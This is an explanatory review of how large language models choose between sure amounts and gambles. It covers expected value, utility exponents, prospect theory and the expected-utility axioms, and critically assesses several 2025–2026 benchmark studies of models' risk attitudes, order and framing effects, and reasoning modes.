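# Expected-value reasoning in language models' choices under risk, and where it breaks down

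## Expected value, risk neutrality and how they are tested in language models

Companies now offer large language models as aids to decisions with uncertain outcomes in hiring, health care and supply chains. Economists and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask the models, as psychologists have long asked people, whether they would take a sure sum or gamble for a larger one. Many recent models answer by multiplying each payoff by its probability and picking the option with the larger total. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of models and concluded that newer ones rely on this procedure more than older ones did. Whether this behavior counts as indifference to risk depends on how one defines the term and how one asks the question.

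### One gamble and what it is worth

Take a choice between $3.50 for sure and a gamble that pays $5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value (EV) is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $0 = $4

A risk-neutral chooser ranks options by expected value (EV) alone, whatever their spread, and so prefers a gamble with an EV of $4 to a sure $3.50. The same chooser would be indifferent between the gamble and a sure $4. A risk-averse chooser would take the sure $4, because risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same EV. Risk seeking is the opposite preference. Most people are risk-averse even over small sums, as Holt and Laury (2002) found in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, using laboratory payoffs of several dollars.

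The standard way to describe such people is expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to the chooser. This worth need not be proportional to money. A common assumption is that a sum x is worth x^r. If r = 1, worth is proportional to money and the chooser is risk-neutral. If r is below 1, each further dollar adds less worth than the one before, and the chooser is risk-averse.

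The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. For this gamble, it is $5 × 0.8^(1/r).

| r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice against a sure $3.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.20 | sure amount |
| 0.8 | $3.78 | gamble |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | $4.00 | gamble |
| 1.5 | $4.31 | gamble |

The chooser with r = 0.8 is risk-averse by definition and would happily accept $3.90 in place of a gamble worth $4 on average. Yet on the question actually asked, this chooser and the risk-neutral one give the same answer. The dividing line comes from setting the two utilities equal. The gamble wins when 0.8 × 5^r is larger than 3.5^r, which happens when r exceeds ln 0.8 / ln 0.7, or about 0.63. So one EV-consistent choice shows that r lies somewhere above 0.63, and risk neutrality is a single point in that range. (A refusal would have said more, since it puts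 r below 0.63 and rules risk neutrality out, at least for a chooser who makes no mistakes.)

Raising both amounts in proportion doesn't move the dividing line, because only the ratio of $3.50 to $5 enters the calculation. The line is therefore the same for $3,500 against an 80% chance of $5,000. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) used that pair as one of three in their tests of 20 models.

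Varying the sure amount narrows the possible range of r. Someone who chooses the gamble over a sure $3.90 but prefers a sure $4.10 to the gamble must have r between about 0.90 and 1.12. Experimenters call a series of such questions a price list, and estimate the certainty equivalent from the point where the chooser switches. Holt and Laury used a similar method with a menu of paired lotteries. Mikaelson and colleagues adapted the price list to language models, offering them a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens.

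The size of the steps between the sure amounts limits how precisely a certainty equivalent can be measured. Several of the models tested had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens for a gamble with an EV of 10, as one would expect from a model that chooses the gamble over 9 sure tokens but takes the sure 10 when the two are exactly tied. It is therefore reasonable to classify these models as risk-neutral, as the study does.

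Even a precise estimate of r applies only to the stakes at which it was measured. In a separate experiment with dollar gambles, the same authors found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was risk-neutral when the EV was $10. When the EV was $10 million, the model's certainty equivalent was about 8% below it. A power function with a single value of r can't fit both results, because the percentage gap between the certainty equivalent and the EV would be the same at every scale.

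Another worry about r is that it combines attitudes toward uncertainty with attitudes toward money. A person might turn down a long shot at a fortune because she dislikes uncertainty or because she has little use for a fortune. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that choices alone don't separate these reasons, and they did not try to measure the models' utility for money or tokens. They argue, however, that maximizing expected dollars is strong evidence that a model is risk neutral, provided there is no reason to think that extra dollars grow more valuable to it.

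### Prospect theory

Human choices depart from expected utility in ways that no value of r can capture. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) gives the best-known account of these departures. The account has three parts, any of which can change the answer to the $3.50 question.

On this account, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, not the total wealth they end up with. If the reference point is what the chooser had before the offer, both options in the example are gains. But if she already thinks of the $3.50 as hers, she sees the gamble as a 0.8 chance of gaining $1.50 and a 0.2 chance of losing $3.50.

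That matters because of loss aversion, the tendency of a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. The usual power value function writes it as a multiplier λ on losses:

v(x) = x^r for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^r for losses

If r = 1, the curve has no bend on either side of the reference point. With λ = 2 and a reference point of $3.50, the gamble is then worth 0.8 × 1.50 − 0.2 × 2 × 3.50 = −0.20, so the chooser keeps her $3.50. She does the same for any λ above about 1.7. If r is below 1, the function also bends in opposite directions on the two sides of the reference point, so people are cautious about gains and often willing to gamble to avoid a loss.

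The remaining part is probability weighting. Kahneman and Tversky replaced probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and mostly too low elsewhere. They suggested that the excess weight on small probabilities may help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A widely used formula, and the one that Ge and colleagues fitted to their models' choices, is

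w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. With γ = 0.6 (an illustrative value), a probability of 0.1 counts as about 0.19, and 0.8 counts as about 0.60. A chooser with those weights, no loss aversion and r = 1 would value the gamble at roughly $3.00 and take the sure $3.50. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) later revised the theory to handle gambles with any number of outcomes and allow different weights for gains and losses, but the calculation is the same for a gamble with a single prize.

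A refusal therefore has at least three possible explanations, and an acceptance is compatible with an even wider range of attitudes to risk. For example, someone with r = 0.9 who treats a probability of 0.8 as if it were 0.75 is cautious in two separate ways but still takes the gamble.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To say that a language model "reasons by expected value" could mean any of the following:

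- The model computes EV in the text it writes.
- The model's choices follow EV: it picks the option with the higher figure.
- The model's choices obey the axioms of expected utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries, and *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) summarizes them. Completeness requires the chooser to be able to rank any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that, in the same case, some probability mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

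The axioms imply that a chooser has some utility function, but it need not be linear in money. The chooser with r = 0.5 from the table can satisfy every axiom while taking $3.50 over a gamble with an expected value of $4. More generally, Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that coherence does not restrict which objective lies behind the behavior. A model could therefore pass every consistency test and have a utility function very different from monetary value.

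Models can compute EV correctly and still choose on other grounds. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave OpenAI models problems in which all the options had equal EV and required them to pick one. The models correctly worked out that the options tied, then chose the risk-free one every time, with one response calling this "a natural tie-breaker". These choices are consistent with maximizing EV, but the EV calculation can't explain them because it doesn't rank tied options. A clearer example is an illustrative trace in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), where the model notes that EV favors the gamble but declines it because its instructions asked it to show fear.

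A model's choices can also match expected value without the model calculating it. For example, a model that always goes for the biggest prize would choose the gamble over the $3.50.

Choices that follow EV almost guarantee that the axioms hold. A chooser who ranked every possible lottery by EV, and was indifferent at ties, would satisfy all four, because EV is expected utility with r = 1. But tests cover only a finite list of questions, and a model that otherwise follows EV may not be indifferent at ties. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when each question stood alone, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, took the gamble in 99.9% of trials where the gamble had the higher EV, 0.2% where it had the lower EV, and 14% where the two options were equal.

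That lean towards safety at ties might be just a habit, since a forced choice gives no way to answer "indifferent". If it is a real preference, it conflicts with continuity. Such a chooser would prefer a sure $4 to the example gamble, and the gamble to a sure $3.99. Continuity then requires some mix of $4 and $3.99 to be exactly as good as the gamble. No mix is, because any chance of getting $3.99 makes the mix's EV lower than the gamble's, and with no such chance the mix is a sure $4, which the chooser prefers to the gamble. An experiment could not detect this violation directly because, as Andrews notes, continuity conditions place no restrictions on choices from a finite collection of options.

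### Putting the question to a model

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a language model as having a distribution over the two answers, whereas a person usually gives just one. Researchers therefore ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Ge and colleagues asked each question 10 times and saw little qualitative change with 50, while Mikaelson and colleagues asked 50 times at each sure amount. Ten repetitions give only a rough estimate for any single question, since 7 gambles out of 10 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

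The spread of answers also depends on a setting called temperature. Lowering it makes the model favor its most probable next word more strongly. If a model that replies with a single letter chooses the gamble 80% of the time at temperature 1, it would do so about 94% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 67% at temperature 2, with no change in its "preferences". Some replies are not among the options offered. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures this with a completeness index, the probability that a reply is one of the options. Ge and colleagues excluded invalid replies from their choice rates.

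To get from valuations to frequencies, most studies assume a logistic choice rule:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

Here β measures decisiveness. In the running example, the gamble is worth $0.50 more than the sure $3.50 to a risk-neutral chooser, who gambles 99% of the time with β = 10 per dollar but only 62% with β = 1. A model that takes the sure $3.50 in a third of its answers may therefore be risk-neutral but noisy, rather than cautious, and telling which requires several different questions.

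Tests can also vary the form of the answer. Ge and colleagues asked for the letter of the chosen option alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They acknowledge that they did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it. This matters because models generate text in order, so an explanation that comes after the letter cannot have influenced it.

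Reasoning models are trained to write out a long line of thought before they answer, while conversational models are tuned to answer directly. A reasoning model has therefore usually done its working before it gives the letter of its answer, whatever the prompt requests. Asking a model in the prompt to think first is a weaker version of the same thing. When Mikaelson and colleagues prompted early OpenAI models this way, with any built-in reasoning mode off, the models' choices moved closer to risk neutrality.

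Swapping the order of the options is an easy and important check for whether a model chooses by position. A model that always picks the first option will gamble in exactly half the trials when both orders are pooled, so it will look indifferent between the options.

In Ge and colleagues' loss version, the choice is between losing $3,500 for sure and losing $5,000 with probability 0.8. The EVs are −$3,500 and −$4,000, so a risk-neutral chooser who gambled for gains should switch to the sure option here. Strictly speaking, the loss version is a different problem from the gain version, not a new description of it, because winning money and losing it are different outcomes. A pure framing test would give the chooser $5 and then offer a choice between a sure loss of $1.50 and a 0.2 chance of losing all $5. The final amounts match the original example, so anyone who cares only about final amounts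 has to choose as before.

Models may also have seen the question already. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1986 that 78% of participants took a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45, and problems of this type have appeared in textbooks and lecture notes ever since, usually alongside the human result and the EV calculation. A model trained on that material could repeat the typical human answer or the "correct" one, and neither would reveal much about how it handles a new gamble. To reduce this risk, Ge and colleagues chose pairs that resemble the classic ones without duplicating them. New numbers prevent word-for-word recall, but they are less effective against a model that has learned the general lesson that multiplying gives the expected answer when a question offers a sure amount or an 80% chance of something larger.

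## Twenty models choosing between simple lotteries

Ge and colleagues gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles, including the choice between $3,500 for sure and an 80% chance of $5,000. They kept the gambles fixed but varied the order of the options and whether the question described gains or losses, gave odds or a list of past outcomes, and asked for reasons. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models nearly always chose the option with the higher EV. Conversational models did so much less reliably, and small changes in the question altered their choices.

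### The gambles and the choosers

| Pair | Option A | Option B | EV of A | EV of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| Sure amount | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| Long shots | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The correct answers for an EV maximizer are A, A, B when the amounts are gains and B, B, A when they are losses.

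Despite their tiny stakes, the long shots are needed to distinguish maximizing EV from choosing by the size of the prize or loss. In the other two pairs, the option with the larger prize also has the higher EV, so a model that ignored probabilities and always chose the larger prize and avoided the larger loss would look like an EV maximizer. A model that always chose the likelier prize and avoided the likelier loss would get the long shots right and the other pairs wrong.

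Six questions use stated odds, with three pairs of lotteries each presented once as gains and once as losses. Another 48 use lists of outcomes instead of odds, with eight different sets of lists for each pair in each version. Each of these 54 questions appears in two orders and with three kinds of requested explanation, for a total of 324 questions per model.

Seven of the models were widely used commercial systems: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek. Seven more were smaller models with downloadable weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family. The remaining six were checkpoints, copies of Olmo models saved partway through training. The human participants came from the survey platform Prolific and earned an average of $24 an hour.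 Excluding those who averaged less than 8 seconds per question did not significantly change the results.

### Two clusters

Ge and colleagues call their EV maximizer *economicus*. To compare a model with it, they recorded how often the model chose a given option in each question and correlated those rates with economicus's, which are always 0 or 1. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for the three frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and below 0.5 for the other four commercial models, which the study classes as conversational. The human participants' correlation was 0.14.

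Models in the same group also resembled each other, with correlations above 0.8, while correlations between models in different groups were typically 0.6 or lower. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all have one model in each group, so the split doesn't follow company lines.

Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest match, at 0.42, and the reasoning models were further from the human pattern than the conversational ones. The human correlation of 0.14 is weak evidence of how people handle gambles in general, because Ge and colleagues modeled their pairs on classic problems that psychologists had devised to show people departing from EV. They name this as the likely reason for the low correlation.

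These correlations measure whether two sets of rates rise and fall together, so a model that chose the higher-EV option only 60% of the time in every question would still score 1. Ge and colleagues also computed the mean squared error, which does penalize such a model, and it typically led to the same conclusions. This isn't a serious problem for the reasoning models, which rarely split their answers.

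The low scores are harder to interpret because quite different ways of choosing can produce them. On the stated-odds questions, a model that always picked the first option would score 0, since every pair appears in both orders. A model that chose the larger prize and avoided the larger loss would score 0.33. One that followed EV in half its answers and picked the first option in the other half would score 0.71. A correlation below 0.5 therefore indicates a large departure from EV but not its direction, and it is not evidence that conversational models are risk-averse.

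The split looks solid for these gambles. Ge and colleagues simulated 1,000 new datasets from the observed choice rates, and the two clusters persisted (p < 0.001). They also tested eight of the models with three different prompt openings. Correlations between reasoning models ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 (mean 0.91), while those between a reasoning and a conversational model ranged from 0.21 to 0.78 (mean 0.31). These checks address noise and phrasing, but they can't show how the models would behave on a fourth pair of gambles.

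Among models of the same kind, larger ones tended to be closer than smaller ones to both economicus and the human participants. But the "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, was closer to both than Gemini 2.5 Flash was.

### Order and framing

Ge and colleagues scored order consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that swapping the two options never changes how often a model chooses each. Reasoning models scored close to 1. Conversational models often changed their choice when the order changed, which no attitude to risk can explain.

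They score framing in a similar way. If p(gain) is the rate of choosing option A when the amounts are gains, and p(loss) is the rate when they are losses, frame consistency is the average over questions of

1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A score of 1 requires reversing the choice completely between gains and losses, as economicus does. Reasoning models again did well and conversational models did badly. Ge and colleagues were surprised to find that people were far closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones, and considerably less influenced by framing than the latter.

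The result is less surprising given that the formula rewards reversing choices between gains and losses. Prospect theory predicts such a reversal, with people playing safe with gains and gambling with losses. In Kahneman and Tversky's original version of the sure-amount problem, 20% of participants gambled on an 80% chance of 4,000 instead of taking a sure 3,000, and 92% gambled when the amounts were losses. The majority went against EV both times, yet the group's frame consistency would be 1 − |0.20 − 0.08| = 0.88. A high score is therefore compatible with the best-known way people depart from EV.

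Pooling also helps the human score. The study treats all 360 participants as a single chooser, so if equal numbers of people switch in opposite directions between versions, the group's rate stays the same. A group that split evenly on every question would score a perfect 1. The human pool was much more divided than any of the frontier models on the study's measure of decisiveness, which is the average share of answers going to the more popular option.

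For conversational models, the formula can count an order effect as a framing effect. If a model always picks the first option and option A is listed first, it chooses A for both gains and losses. Its frame consistency is then 0, even though it never responded to the words "win" or "lose". A model that overlooked the word "lose" and chose as if for gains would get the same score. Some of the apparent sensitivity to framing may therefore be sensitivity to position, and the published scores don't show how much.

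### Reading the odds from past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its results than when they read its odds, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. Ge and colleagues tested language models on a version in which each option is a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, drawn at random from the same gambles. An 80% chance of $5,000 becomes a row of 5,000s with a few zeros mixed in, and the sure amount becomes a row of 3,500s. The models read finished lists rather than learning from their own bets.

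When lists replaced stated odds, all the frontier models chose less like economicus and more like people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more. The conversational models changed a lot. They had differed considerably in how close they came to economicus and to people when the odds were stated, but they became more alike with lists, and correlations among the open conversational models exceeded 0.68 regardless of model size. The human participants, by contrast, chose more like economicus when they saw lists.

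The models' behavior with the lists probably isn't explained by the lists being too long. The frontier conversational models departed further from their behavior with stated odds as the lists got shorter, whereas a problem with long inputs should have had a larger effect at 100 outcomes than at 20. Two lists of 100 payoffs are also short compared with what these models routinely process.

Difficulty with arithmetic is a more plausible explanation. With stated odds, finding the better option takes one multiplication for each gamble. With lists, the model has to count or average up to 200 numbers. A reasoning model can do this in its trace, but a conversational model that replies with a single letter has nowhere to write out the calculation. The gap would then reflect a difference in calculation more than in preference, though the study did not test this directly.

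Chance variation in the lists is a further complication, because the gamble with the higher EV doesn't always have the higher average over 20 draws. If the two lists are independent, the option with the higher true EV comes out ahead in only about 54% of cases for the near tie and 58% for the long shots. For the sure amount, the figure is about 80%, and in another 11% of cases the options tie because the gamble pays out exactly 14 times in 20, for an average of $3,500. Even with 100 draws, the higher-EV option in the near tie comes out ahead close to half the time.

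A model that averaged every list correctly would therefore often choose against the hidden odds, even though its choices were right given the information it had. If economicus follows the hidden odds, such a model would score lower, especially when the lists are short, which would resemble the pattern in the conversational models. The small shift in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 suggests either that the benchmark used the averages of the displayed lists or that those lists happened to favor the same options as the hidden odds.

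In slides about the study, Ge and colleagues warn that a test using only explicit probabilities may overstate how rational a model is. Their results support this for conversational models. Outside the laboratory, decision-makers seldom receive precise probabilities and much more often have a record of past outcomes.

### Asking for a reason

All the models chose somewhat differently when the prompt asked for an explanation, and the conversational models changed more than the others. Asking for a one-sentence explanation typically brought choices closer to EV than asking for a mathematical explanation or for none.

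The prompts ask the model to respond with "A" or "B" plus a brief sentence or a brief mathematical explanation, which encourages it to give the letter first. If it does, any change in its choice must come from the request for an explanation, not from the explanation itself. Because the study did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after, its results can't show whether explaining helps a model choose.

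There is better evidence on reasoning that comes before the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early OpenAI models moved toward risk neutrality when a prompt made them think before answering. They found a similar effect when one prompt showed all the sure amounts together, which makes them easier to compare with the gamble than asking about each separately. Both changes gave the models more opportunity to work out the EV before answering. If the mathematical explanations in the Ge study had reliably come before the letter, they would probably have helped at least as much as a single sentence did. They didn't, which is some reason to think many were written after the letter, though a rushed calculation could also go wrong.

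Asking for an explanation of the result has a smaller effect on reasoning models, which makes sense because a model that has already worked through the problem in its trace has less to gain.

### Does mathematical training cause the split?

Ge and colleagues suggest that later training affects whether a model chooses like a conversational model or a reasoning model. They compared pairs of open models that share a family and size but differ in that training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was clearly in the reasoning group. The instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B split the same way, as did the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo-3-7B.

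This design is much better than comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1, which could differ in almost any way. But the models in each pair still differ in more than mathematics. This is clearest for the Olmo pair, because its developers published the training recipe. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the family's technical report, the Think models learned from long worked solutions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. Training on any of these subjects might have produced the change, and so might learning to write out long reasoning on any subject.

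The Instruct model's history is more awkward for the claim. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) sets out how the 7B versions are related. Training after the initial model has three stages:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers
- preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for good answers

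The developers started Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the Think version after supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the untrained base, and then trained it on about 2.2 million more examples with the reasoning traces removed. It therefore had the same mathematical fine-tuning as the Think version, but it still chooses like a conversational model.

Mathematical training therefore isn't sufficient, at least for Olmo. Later training may have overwritten its effect on choices, or the effect may depend on the model writing out its reasoning when it chooses, which the Think version does and the Instruct version has learned not to do. Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a more direct way to tell which explanation is right.

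The six checkpoints narrow the question only slightly. Ge and colleagues report that the other parts of the training pipeline had limited impact, which suggests that preference tuning and reinforcement learning did not create the split. But every Think checkpoint comes after supervised fine-tuning, by which point the model had already learned most of its mathematics. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7B Think model scored 94.4% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, after fine-tuning, 92.4% after preference tuning and 95.1% at the end. Mathematical ability hardly varies among these checkpoints, so comparing them can't show what it contributes. The common base model had also improved greatly at mathematics earlier, during the second stage of pretraining, when its composite score rose from 23.5 to 59.8.

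The Olmo family includes models that could test the hypothesis more cleanly. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to make four versions, one each for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general tasks. If the mathematics version alone began to choose by EV, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

Some results appear to count against it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open models pairs of randomly generated lotteries and fitted many kinds of utility function, including a linear one, to their choices. They then measured how often the best function predicted choices that had not been used to fit it.

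| Model | Kind of model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematical | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 60.1% |

Wang and colleagues found that the mathematical and reasoning models were harder to predict than either instruction-tuned model, although a linear utility function should have predicted them very well if their mathematical or reasoning training had made them maximize EV.

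The questions may partly explain this, because some offered two lotteries with equal EV, and a risk-neutral model's answers to those could be arbitrary. If half the questions were ties and the model chose at random on them, even the correct utility function would predict only about 75% of its choices. The figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is close to that, but the figure for the distilled Llama model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, is well below it. The Llama model's choices either were erratic or followed a rule that none of the fitted functions could express. The Qwen model may also differ from the one Ge and colleagues tested, which was the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math.

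Evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that training matters even without a long reasoning trace. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered them the 50% chance of 20 tokens with built-in reasoning off, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 and 9.29 for GPT-5.1, which belong to opposite groups in the Ge study. These averages include conditions in which the prompt asked for reasoning, so they don't isolate immediate answers, but they make it unlikely that GPT-5.1's closeness to EV depends entirely on its reasoning mode. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed in training between the two models, or how much of that was mathematics.

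### What the fitted parameters can establish

Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. Its parameters are the exponent r on money (which they call σ), γ for probability weighting, and separate measures of decisiveness for gains and losses. Economicus corresponds to r = 1 and γ = 1, with decisiveness at the upper limit of 1,000.

The fitted exponent r was 0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo-3-Think. Read literally, these values make GPT-5.1 mildly risk-averse and Olmo-3-Think clearly risk-seeking. If probabilities are not distorted, they imply that a 50% chance of 20 tokens is worth about 9.0 certain tokens to GPT-5.1 and 11.9 to Olmo-3-Think. Yet both fits reproduce the models' choices almost perfectly, and both models choose very much like economicus.

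The explanation is that three pairs of gambles can't locate r precisely. Each pair has its own dividing line, like the 0.63 found earlier for the sure amount. If γ = 1, the EV-consistent choice requires the following:

| Pair | Condition on r |
|---|---|
| Near tie | above ln(34/33) / ln(100/96), about 0.73 |
| Sure amount | above ln(0.8) / ln(0.7), about 0.63 |
| Long shots | below ln(2) / ln(7/4), about 1.24 |

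The loss versions add no information, because the fitted value function treats a loss as the mirror image of a gain. Any r between 0.73 and 1.24 therefore gives the same six answers as economicus. A model that gives all six answers could have a certainty equivalent anywhere from about 7.8 to 11.4 for the 20-token gamble. At the bottom of that range, it would give up more than a fifth of the gamble's EV to avoid risk, making it almost as cautious as GPT-4.1 was in the Mikaelson experiment.

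Olmo-3-Think's r of 1.33 lies outside the range, but a chooser with that r also gives all six EV-consistent answers when γ = 1.1, which slightly reduces the weight of small probabilities. Many combinations of parameter values fit these answers about equally well, so an optimizer has little basis for selecting one.

"Near risk-neutral" fairly describes the reasoning models' choices, but it is a much less secure description of their attitude to risk. They answered these questions as a risk-neutral chooser would, but so would many choosers who are not risk-neutral. Telling them apart would require more gambles, with dividing lines closer to r = 1 on either side.

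Loss aversion is even less certain. The usual formula represents it as a multiplier, λ, on losses, but in a choice between two losses λ applies to both options, so its effect can't be separated from that of greater decisiveness. Ge and colleagues therefore replaced λ with separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses, and treated their ratio as a stand-in for loss aversion. A high ratio means that a model responds more sharply to differences between losses than between gains. None of the three pairs combines a gain with a loss, and the ratio doesn't show whether the model would refuse an even bet to win $12 or lose $10, which is how loss aversion usually appears.

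### Newer models

All the models in the Ge study date from 2025 or earlier. Mikaelson and colleagues have since tested four newer ones with the 20-token gamble, leaving reasoning at each provider's default setting. The table shows the largest change in certainty equivalent, in tokens, when they varied one feature of the question.

| Model | Order of options | Sure amounts shown together or separately | Response format |
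|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |

The researchers also tried 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 versions with an added sentence that should have made no difference, such as a statement that a financial advisor would review the answer. After they excluded the most extreme fifth of the variants, the effect on Gemini, GPT and Grok was practically zero, but Claude Opus 5's answers still shifted by almost one token.

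This confirms that order and phrasing barely matter for three of the four models. Claude Opus 5, a strong current model, does respond to order, so capable new models may not all behave like the reasoning group. The trend in the OpenAI series is clearer. With built-in reasoning off, the full-size GPT-5.6 averaged 9.49 tokens, which counts as risk-neutral on this price list, and the smaller versions were within half a token of that.

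This is a partial replication. The gamble always had explicitly stated even odds and offered only gains, so the replication doesn't test the effect of loss frames or outcome lists. However, it measures the certainty equivalent far more finely than the three pairs could, which strengthens the case that these particular models are risk-neutral at small stakes.

On losses, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* provides newer estimates from nine models. Their λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Under repeated resampling, λ was between 1.005 and 1.04 for GPT-5-nano and between 1.07 and 1.28 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The classic human estimate is 2.25, and a recent meta-analysis gives 1.96. Although choices in this study largely tracked EV, prospect theory still described eight of the nine models better than the alternatives, partly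 because it could account for their preference for the sure option when the EVs were equal. None of the fitted theories described the ninth model, Llama 4 Maverick, well.

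## Gambles with deliberation switched on and off

Tak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the larger Qwen3-8B, each with and without a written reasoning trace before the answer. This gives a cleaner comparison than the pairs of open models in the Ge study, because the network is the same in both modes and only the trace differs. Tak and colleagues also tested the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo-3-7B and two Llama 3.1 models, which have no thinking mode. With thinking on, the models were more consistent and their choices usually followed EV. Most exceptions came when the EVs were tied or unknown, or when the prompt called for something else.

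### Testing the axioms

Tak and colleagues wrote a separate set of questions for each of the four axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Questions | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same choice twice, with the options in opposite orders | Changing the answer, or refusing to compare the options |
| Transitivity | Every pair from a set of three options | A cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
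| Continuity | A sure $20, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 | Switching between the two more than once |
| Independence | A choice between two options, then the same choice after mixing each with a third | Reversing the original preference |

Thinking models complied more often than non-thinking ones, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-thinking models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". That conclusion seems too broad, because the largest model they tested has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 came close to risk neutrality with its reasoning mode off.

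The tests are also easier to pass than the names of the axioms suggest. The prompt for the continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so a high score on them partly reflects following that instruction. A cautious chooser could also pass, because they would still switch from the sure $20 to the gamble only once. Someone with r = 0.5 would switch when p was between 55% and 60%, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral chooser.

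The published example of an independence question is particularly easy. It turns a choice between $30 and $20 into a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less will pass. Kahneman and Tversky's problems are harder because neither option is plainly better. Most of their participants took a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but when the researchers divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Both independence and EV maximization rule out that reversal.

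A consistent answer also doesn't always match the reasoning before it. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, the model went back and forth in its reasoning trace over whether an AI could prefer either amount, since it can't receive money. It concluded "Indifferent" in the trace, then chose the $30 in its answer.

### Coherent choices that ignore expected value

High consistency scores predate reasoning models. Andrews describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets between two goods at varying prices. They scored its choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others for consistency, on an index with a maximum of 1. A score of 0.99 means that shrinking every budget by 1% removes the contradictions. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable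 experiments. Andrews notes that the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that richer settings might be more demanding.

A score like this doesn't show that a model is risk-neutral. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, another pays $1 if it lands tails, and the chooser has a fixed budget to spend on them. A risk-neutral chooser spends it all on whichever ticket is cheaper. An extremely risk-averse one buys equal numbers of each at any prices, which guarantees the same payoff either way. Both are always consistent in their choices, so both score 1.

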